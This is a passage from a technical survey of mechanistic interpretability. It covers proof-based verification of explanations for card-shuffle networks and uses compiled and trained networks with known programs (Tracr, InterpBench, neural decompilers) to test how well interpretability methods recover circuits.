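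The interventions hadn't exposed these gaps. Wu and colleagues repeated them on networks trained to add numbers modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group lacks the kind of cosets that the elimination account needs, so the account can't be true of these networks. The results were still similar. Exchanging the two sets of input weights lowered accuracy to about 4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent in the shuffle networks. Reversing the sign of one set lowered it to zero in both kinds of network, while reversing both sets did no harm. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value slightly improved the addition networks and also helped the shuffle networks. Stander and colleagues had predicted these effects correctly, but a network with a different algorithm shows them too.

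### A circuit with 25 units

Wu and colleagues looked more closely at which numbers each unit uses. In the simplest circuit they found, each of the five places has a numerical mark, and there is one unit for each of the 25 combinations of a card and a final place.

The shuffle performed first moves card 2 to some intermediate place. The shuffle performed next moves the card in some intermediate place to place 4. The unit for card 2 and place 4 subtracts the mark of card 2's intermediate place from the mark of the place that supplies place 4. If the two places are the same, the combined shuffle moves card 2 to place 4, and the difference is 0. If the difference is positive, the unit switches on and lowers the score of every answer that moves card 2 to place 4.

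The right answer never loses points, because all five differences that affect it are 0. For a wrong answer, the circuit subtracts the same five marks from one another in a different order. These differences still add up to 0, but if the marks are all different, some of the differences aren't 0, so at least one is positive and the answer loses points. The right answer therefore always has the highest score. This is a process of elimination, as Stander and colleagues had thought, but it uses the matrix representations that Chughtai and colleagues had found. The trained networks add together several such circuits, based on different representations.

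To measure how well this explains a network, the verifier carries out four steps:

1. It builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It calculates the idealized network's margin, which is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one.
3. For each input, it calculates a limit on how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. It counts the inputs for which the margin is larger than this limit, since the real network must be right on those.

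The idealized network has the same margin for every pair of shuffles, so the verifier has to run it only once. With *m* units and *n* shuffles, the number of operations is proportional to *mn*² for this verifier and *mn*³ for brute force. The measured time fell only modestly, from 2.20 seconds to 0.75. These times don't include the automatic search needed to find the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest bound. This selection doesn't weaken the result, as it would in a test on random inputs, because every bound is valid.

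### Half the networks

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with 128 hidden units, on the shuffles of five cards. Brute force showed that nearly all the networks' answers were right. The verifier guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, and the average guarantee across all 100 was 50.4 per cent. A verifier based on the elimination account of Stander and colleagues gave a vacuous bound for every network.

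The bounds were near 100 per cent for about half of the networks and zero for the other half. On inspection, 45 networks didn't fit the explanation. In some, the marks differed between units of the same circuit. These networks tended to have larger weights and a higher prediction error, which suggests that training had settled on a poor solution. In others, the circuit lacked units for some combinations. Wu and colleagues speculate that such a network approximates the full sum from the units it has, much as the addition networks approximate an integral. For the 55 networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7 per cent.

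All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier papers described, so a researcher who checked only those properties would have concluded that every network used the same algorithm. The attempt at a proof showed that almost half did something that nobody had explained. The match between zero bounds and unexplained networks is partly built into the verifier, which checks that the marks are constant before it calculates anything else. But the explanation could still have failed to give a good bound for networks that passed this check, and it gave a good bound for most of them.

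The share of unexplained networks was similar for shuffles of four cards, at 48 per cent. It was 78 per cent for the group of 60 five-card shuffles that an even number of swaps can produce. Circuits for this group need many units relative to its size, and the networks tended to lack some of them.

The explanation also solved a puzzle unrelated to accuracy. Chughtai and colleagues had noticed that networks learn one representation much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. According to the explanation, a complete circuit needs at least 25 units for the common representation and at least 100 for the rare one.

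### What a loose bound means

A loose bound can result from a flaw in the explanation or in the proof. In the pairs proof for the largest of four numbers, for example, a better way of adding limits doubled the guarantee without any change in the network. There is no formal procedure for turning an account in words into a verifier, so Wu and colleagues wrote the verifier for the elimination account themselves, and they concede that some of its worst-case assumptions may have been harsher than necessary. They conclude that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, while a loose one is only weak evidence against it.

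It makes sense to use interventions to reject explanations and proofs to support them. If an explanation predicts that an intervention will have no effect and the network's accuracy collapses, the explanation is probably wrong. A correct prediction is weaker evidence, because other explanations may predict the same result, as happened with the networks that add modulo 53.

Another objection is that accuracy on a task does not measure agreement with the network. Suppose a network is right on 60 per cent of inputs, and an explanation predicts every one of its answers, including the mistakes. No verifier can guarantee more than 60 per cent accuracy. Dividing by the true accuracy raises the tightness to 1, but an explanation that predicts none of the mistakes could also reach 1. This is Zhou's conflict between fidelity and accuracy again. It makes little difference for networks that are almost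 always right, but would matter a lot for a language model.

Gross and colleagues allow any score that can be calculated from an input and the network's output, so a verifier could count agreement with a candidate program instead of accuracy. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) does something similar for layers of GPT-2, with proven bounds on the gap between a layer and its surrogate. The verifier for the shuffle networks already contains most of what is needed, since its third step bounds the difference between the real and idealized scores on every input. Wherever the margin is larger than that bound, the two networks must choose the same answer. This held for all 14,400 inputs in one of the 100 networks, so the idealized network is provably a behaviourally sound translation of that network if we count only the chosen answer.

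How well an explanation does also depends on the choice of score. Using the same explanation, Wu and colleagues got excellent bounds on accuracy for many of the networks but no meaningful bounds on prediction error, which depends on how confident the answers are.

### Proofs without a person to write them

Each of these verifiers took people a lot of work and applies to only one task and one network design. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a proof automatically from a *crosscoder*, a surrogate that describes the states of many layers with one shared set of features. These features serve as the explanation, and the same method would work for any network that has a crosscoder.

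The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Errors build up as they do in Andric's bound for language models, so this bound also grows quickly. Each layer adds a new error, much of which arises when several features act on the same unit. ReLU is applied to their sum, so the verifier can't work out each feature's effect separately and add up the results.

The researchers measured this interaction in a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest feature supplied only 30 per cent of the total input a unit received from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy in describing the network, and to 92 per cent with a 25 per cent increase in error. The researchers then kept only the strongest feature for each unit in the model's middle layer. This preserved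 63 per cent of the full crosscoder's performance with a moderate penalty, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

The bounds are useful for a single MLP layer but vacuous for the whole model. The researchers had expected this, because a crosscoder lists features without showing how the network computes one from another. They therefore regard the measure of interaction as their main result. For now, useful proofs of this kind about a whole network are limited to single-layer networks.

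### Proofs among other criteria

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) ask more generally why anyone should prefer one explanation of a network to another. They begin with the two accounts of the shuffle networks, which they describe as mutually inconsistent. The proposed mechanisms do differ, but that description is too strong, because Wu and colleagues, including Jaburi, combined the observations behind the two accounts.

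Their answer is a list of "explanatory virtues" from the philosophy of science, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. Some of them have exact definitions. *Accuracy* is the probability that the explanation gives to the data it was based on, and *fruitfulness* is the probability it gives to new data. *Simplicity* can mean the number of things the explanation refers to, the length of its description, or the length of the shortest program that produces it, and these measures can rank explanations differently. An explanation is *hard to vary* if no small change to it improves

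log(accuracy) − complexity

Patching an explanation to account for one awkward observation usually adds more complexity than it is worth. *Unification* means connecting observations that would otherwise seem unrelated. Any explanation must be falsifiable and describe a chain of causes. When several meet these conditions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary.

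They compared four methods of interpretability and found compact proofs promising because such proofs account for many of these virtues. An explanation that fits the network gives a tighter bound, and one that treats many inputs alike gives a proof that takes less compute to check. Few other methods penalize complexity. Causal scrubbing, for example, gives a perfect score to a hypothesis under which everything matters, whereas a verifier given that hypothesis would have to check the inputs by brute force. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different formal criterion that also scores explanations by both faithfulness and complexity.

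But the amount of computation needed to check an explanation is an imperfect measure of its simplicity, because a reader may still find a quickly checked explanation hard to follow. The explanation of a shuffle network assigns a representation and a set of vectors to each of 128 units, which suits a computer verifier better than a human reader. A bound on a fixed domain also doesn't measure fruitfulness. The account of Wu and colleagues would have received the same bounds even if it hadn't explained why networks prefer one representation to another.

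## Checking the tests on networks whose program is known

A criterion for judging translations can itself be wrong. Researchers can't detect the mistake on an ordinary trained network, because nobody has an independent account of how the network works. If they build a network to carry out a chosen program, they can apply the criterion to translations they already know to be sound or unsound. They can then count the *false acceptances* (unsound translations that pass) and *false rejections* (sound translations that fail).

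False acceptances and false rejections both need to be counted, because a criterion that accepts everything has no false rejections. When most candidates are unsound, even a low rate of false acceptance can mean that most accepted translations are wrong. Suppose one candidate in a hundred is sound, and a criterion accepts every sound candidate and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 100 sound ones and 495 unsound ones, so about five out of six accepted translations are wrong.

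The tester also has to decide whether the criterion should detect behavioural or internal soundness. Accepting |x − y| for the two-unit network on Boolean inputs is correct if the criterion is meant to detect behavioural soundness, but a false acceptance if it is meant to detect internal soundness.

Scheurer and colleagues tested causal scrubbing on computations whose steps they knew. A few handmade examples can show that an error is possible, but estimating how often it happens requires many networks, which means generating them automatically.

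### Compiling a program into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, presented a compiler that turns a RASP program into the weights of a transformer. Take a program that counts how often each token occurs:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==)
count = selector_width(same)
```

For the input "a b a", the program returns 2, 1, 2. The first line compares every pair of positions, and the second counts the matches for each position. Tracr turns the comparison into the query and key weights of an attention head. A head can only average, so an MLP after it converts the average into a count (Baker, 2023, *Inverse Tracr*, Cambridge master's thesis). Operations that don't depend on each other can share a layer.

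The network is constructed without training, so the ground truth is known. Each variable has its own place in the list of numbers that passes between layers, usually with one entry per possible value. The tester therefore knows the alignment map as well as the program.

This guarantee depends on the compiler being correct. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, report that Tracr gives errors on some valid programs and compiles others incorrectly, such as those that average numerical values over more than one position. They discarded these programs using Tracr's own validator and a set of test inputs, a simple form of the translation validation that Pnueli and colleagues proposed. They also warn that two different programs may compile to the same weights. In that case, the network is not enough to determine which program was the source.

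### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues built InterpBench in 2024 to provide networks that look more like ordinary ones. For most of its 86 networks, a new transformer learned to imitate a compiled one through *strict interchange intervention training*. This training swaps internal values between runs in both networks and penalizes any difference in the resulting outputs. It also penalizes the new network if swapping values outside the intended circuit affects its output. The new network ends up with the same circuit as the compiled one, but its weights are distributed more like those of a conventionally trained network.

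The ground truth now depends on whether training succeeded, and training often fails. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, applied the procedure to 30 further programs. Twenty-one of the resulting networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs, and one program took too long to compile. The remaining eight may be the easier programs.

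Using InterpBench's networks to judge interchange interventions is also somewhat circular. Each network is trained until swaps in it have the same effects as swaps in its source, so it will pass a test that makes such swaps. If passing doesn't guarantee the right mechanism, as the examples of parasite features suggest, a network in InterpBench could have the wrong mechanism and still pass. Tracr doesn't have this problem because it calculates the weights directly.

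The benchmark is also less varied than its size suggests. Of the 84 networks that come from RASP programs, Tan and colleagues excluded 48 because each had the same circuit as one of eight others, and one more because the released network was defective.

### How well methods recover the circuit

InterpBench mostly tests methods that search for circuits. The right answer is a list of connections, so a false acceptance is a connection that the method wrongly includes and a false rejection is one it wrongly leaves out. Tan and colleagues ran several methods on 16 networks with 38 to 128 components and 110 to 1,520 possible connections:

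- ACDC tries removing connections one at a time and makes the removal permanent if the output hardly changes.
- EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of every removal at once. A variant, EAP-IG, averages gradients taken at several points between two inputs.
- Subnetwork Probing trains gates on all the connections, or on whole components, much as D-RASP pruning does.

The main score, *edge AUROC*, is the probability that a method ranks a random connection from the circuit above a random one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Over all possible cut-offs, the median score was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG, 0.960 for EAP and about 0.85 for both forms of Subnetwork Probing. When Tan and colleagues used only ten circuit sizes, which they consider the fairer comparison, EAP-IG came first.

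A stricter measure gives less favourable results than these high scores. In the table, each method could choose at most as many connections as the known circuit contains. *Precision* is the share of chosen connections that belong to the circuit, and *recall* is the share of the circuit that the method found. The last column measures how far a method's circuits depart from the network's behaviour, averaged over circuits of many sizes (0 is best). The last three rows are methods that Tan and colleagues introduced or adapted.

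| Method | Precision | Recall | Departure from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.708 | 0.562 | 0.043 |
| EAP | 0.600 | 0.586 | 0.168 |
| EAP-IG | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.054 |
| Subnetwork Probing, connections | 0.500 | 0.473 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork Probing, components | 0.500 | 0.362 | 0.138 |
| PGExplainer | 0.500 | 0.487 | 0.105 |
| Graph Circuit Learning | 0.534 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| The same without message passing | 0.381 | 0.300 | 0.190 |

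Precision and recall are medians over the 16 networks, and the last column is a mean. Even ACDC, which had the highest precision, typically got about three in ten of its connections wrong and missed over 40 per cent of the circuit.

AUROC hides this because circuits are sparse. The median network has 262 connections, and the median circuit contains 5.7 per cent of its network's connections, or about 15 in a network of that size. If a method picks 15 connections and gets 8 right, nearly half of its circuit is wrong. But its false acceptance rate is below 3 per cent, because it wrongly accepted only 7 of the 247 connections outside the true circuit.

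Researchers who study an ordinary network don't know its circuit, so they usually judge a method by how well its circuits preserve the network's behaviour. On these networks, Subnetwork Probing on connections scores better than EAP by that criterion (0.047 against 0.168, last column), although EAP recovers more of the known circuit with greater precision. Preserving behaviour is therefore an unreliable guide to whether a circuit contains the right connections.

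One reason is that the methods remove a connection by replacing the value it carries with its value on a second, altered input. If the two values happen to be the same, removing the connection has no effect, even though the program uses it.

Sixteen networks are also too few to certify a method. Even if a method had recovered all 16 circuits perfectly, its failure rate on networks made in the same way could have been as high as 17 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

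### Learning what circuits look like

The established methods all start from scratch on each network. Tan and colleagues asked whether a model trained on known circuits could recognize one in a new network. Their *Graph Circuit Learning* uses a graph neural network, which keeps a list of numbers for each item in a graph and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring items. In the version they selected, the items are the connections of the network being studied, and two connections are neighbours if information can flow from one into the other. The starting numbers come from that network's internal values on an original and an altered input, and from gradients.

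This exchange between neighbours, called *message passing*, should help because the effect of removing one connection can depend on another. If δ stands for the change in output, the interaction between connections 1 and 2 is

I = δ(both removed) − δ(1 removed) − δ(2 removed)

Suppose a unit outputs 1 when at least one of two signals arrives, and both signals arrive. Removing either signal alone doesn't change the output, but removing both lowers it by 1, so I is −1 − 0 − 0 = −1. A method that removes connections one at a time from the full network would rate both connections as useless.

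The training set contained 25 networks with known circuits, and the test used the 16 networks described above. Tan and colleagues grouped networks with matching programs or circuits and never split a group between training and testing. The grouping makes the test fairer, but the 25 training networks formed only seven groups, so the model had little variety to learn from.

The median AUROC on the test networks was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a version without message passing. That gap of 0.020 isn't much larger than the standard deviation between training runs, which was about 0.014. The gap in precision, 0.534 against 0.381, is more convincing.

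The model transferred to unfamiliar tasks and to larger networks. The training networks had at most 262 connections, while one test network had 1,520. But the model had no advantage over the best methods that need no training on known circuits. PGExplainer also had a slightly higher median AUROC, at 0.950. Tan and colleagues adapted it from a tool for explaining graph neural networks and fitted it separately to each network. All the test networks came from the same kind of training as those in the training set, and Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to such networks.

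### Decompilers trained on compiled networks

Even a perfect list of connections doesn't show what each part computes. A decompiler is meant to recover the program itself, and Tracr can produce as many training examples for it as needed. Thurnherr and Riesen generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to write the program when given the weights. Each compiled network had 8 to 42 weight matrices, and the decompiler read each matrix as a single piece of at most 2,000 numbers, so the networks had at most about 84,000 weights.

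The decompiler was tested on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one, it predicted each piece of the program from the true pieces before it. In the other, it used its own earlier predictions in place of the true pieces.

| Result | Given the true program so far | Given only its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the source | 30% | 26% |
| Runs without error | 60% | 91% |
| Equivalent to the source | 41% | 73% |

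The paper's abstract reports exact recovery of over 30 per cent and equivalence of over 70 per cent, but these figures come from different columns. The right-hand column, with 26 per cent exact recovery and 73 per cent equivalence, is the relevant one because nobody has the true program of an unknown network.

Equivalence is much higher in that column because a program often has several correct versions. For example, two lines that don't depend on each other can go in either order. If the decompiler writes line B first but is then given the true program's first line, A, it will write B again and never write A. If it is given its own output instead, it can continue with A.

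Requiring an exact copy would therefore wrongly reject many programs. In one of Thurnherr and Riesen's examples, the source applies abs(x) to a variable, while the decompiled program keeps *x* if it is positive and returns 0 otherwise. The two differ at −2, but the variable is a count and never negative, so the decompiled program is behaviourally sound.

Comparing outputs has the opposite weakness. Thurnherr and Riesen don't state how many inputs they used for the 73 per cent figure. For a related analysis they used 1,000 per program. With that many, two programs could match on every input tested and still disagree on up to 0.3 per cent of all inputs. Random programs can also be very easy to match. Baker, who generated programs in a similar way, found that they often return the same value for every input, and any other program that always returns that value would count as equivalent. A score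 for guessing a common program without looking at the weights would help interpret the 73 per cent.

Some of the exact copies may also be memorized. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 5 per cent were duplicates. A new program is more likely to have a duplicate among 533,000 training programs than among 10,000, so unless Thurnherr and Riesen removed the duplicates, some of the test programs were also in the decompiler's training data.

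Baker's thesis also reports a success rate of 73 per cent, but this is the share of individual program tokens that the decompiler got right. It reproduced only 0.3 to 0.4 per cent of whole programs exactly, despite having 774 million parameters and about 900,000 training examples. Part of the gap comes from the scoring, because leaving out one line shifts all the later lines and makes them count as wrong. The decompiler also had trouble with operations that apply a function to each position. Tracr can merge several of these into one MLP, and the decompiler often missed one.

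Langosco, who co-supervised the thesis, pursued the same idea with colleagues in *Towards Meta-Models for Automated Interpretability* (2024). According to Bau Lab's *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, they trained models to generate RASP code from compiled networks and to detect trojans (planted hidden behaviours) in image classifiers.

Thurnherr and Riesen's data could also support a harder test of criteria for internal soundness. About 60 per cent of the sampled programs gave the same outputs as another program on all 1,000 inputs, though few had identical code. A tester would first have to exclude pairs that differ only trivially, such as in the order of their lines. The tester could then compile one program from a remaining pair into a network and offer the other as its translation. The translation would pass a comparison of outputs, and the tester could see whether it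 fails an intervention test.

### From tidy networks to trained ones

Compiled networks are much sparser and tidier than trained ones, so a method can pass on them and fail on others. For instance, a test that matches each variable with its own group of units suits Tracr, which stores each variable in separate units. The same test wrongly rejected the correct program for the small network that stored its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees.

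Compiled networks also differ from trained ones in the order of their units. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged, so a layer of 20 units has more than two quintillion equivalent arrangements. A compiler always arranges units by the same rules, and a decompiler can come to rely on this, but ordinary training follows no such rules.

InterpBench networks have more natural weights than Tracr's but keep Tracr's basic design, which has no layer norm. When Huang and colleagues decompiled ordinarily trained transformers into D-RASP, their method failed on several networks because it couldn't linearize layer norm. A test on Tracr or InterpBench networks would have skipped that step.

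Baker's thesis provides some direct evidence of how quickly performance can fall. Baker made compiled networks less sparse by training a matrix that compressed the list passed between layers into half the space, leaving the rest of each network as compiled. Decompilers trained on the resulting networks overfitted badly, meaning that they learned their training examples but not a rule that worked on new ones. Shrinking the decompiler from 377 million to 10 million parameters reduced the problem but didn't solve it. The data set was also much smaller, with 150,000 distinct networks, so the less tidy weights may not be the only cause. The labels were also less exact, because Baker kept any compressed network that matched its original at least 90 per cent of the time and had an internal error below a set limit. The source program could therefore be an unsound translation of the network it labelled.

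Size is another obstacle. Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. At that ratio, a decompiler for GPT-2 small would need about 120 billion parameters.

The usual reply is that known programs can still rule methods out. If a criterion accepts a false account of a simple network, there is little reason to trust it on a complicated one. The five-unit Boolean network, for example, was enough to expose the flaw in cross-layer transcoders. Lindner and colleagues similarly argue that Tracr can be used to calibrate methods, though they concede that nobody is likely to compile a full language model with it.

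The reply holds for criteria meant to work on any network, but it is weaker for methods designed for trained networks, because a compiled network can be an unfair test of them. Baker suspected that most gradients were zero when training on compiled networks, because few parts are active on any one input. A method that relies on gradients, such as EAP, could fail for that reason and still work on a trained network. Before rejecting such a method, a tester should try it on a less artificial network whose program is also known. InterpBench provides such networks, and *Learning Transformer Programs* provides others that can be converted into programs, though their design is restricted.
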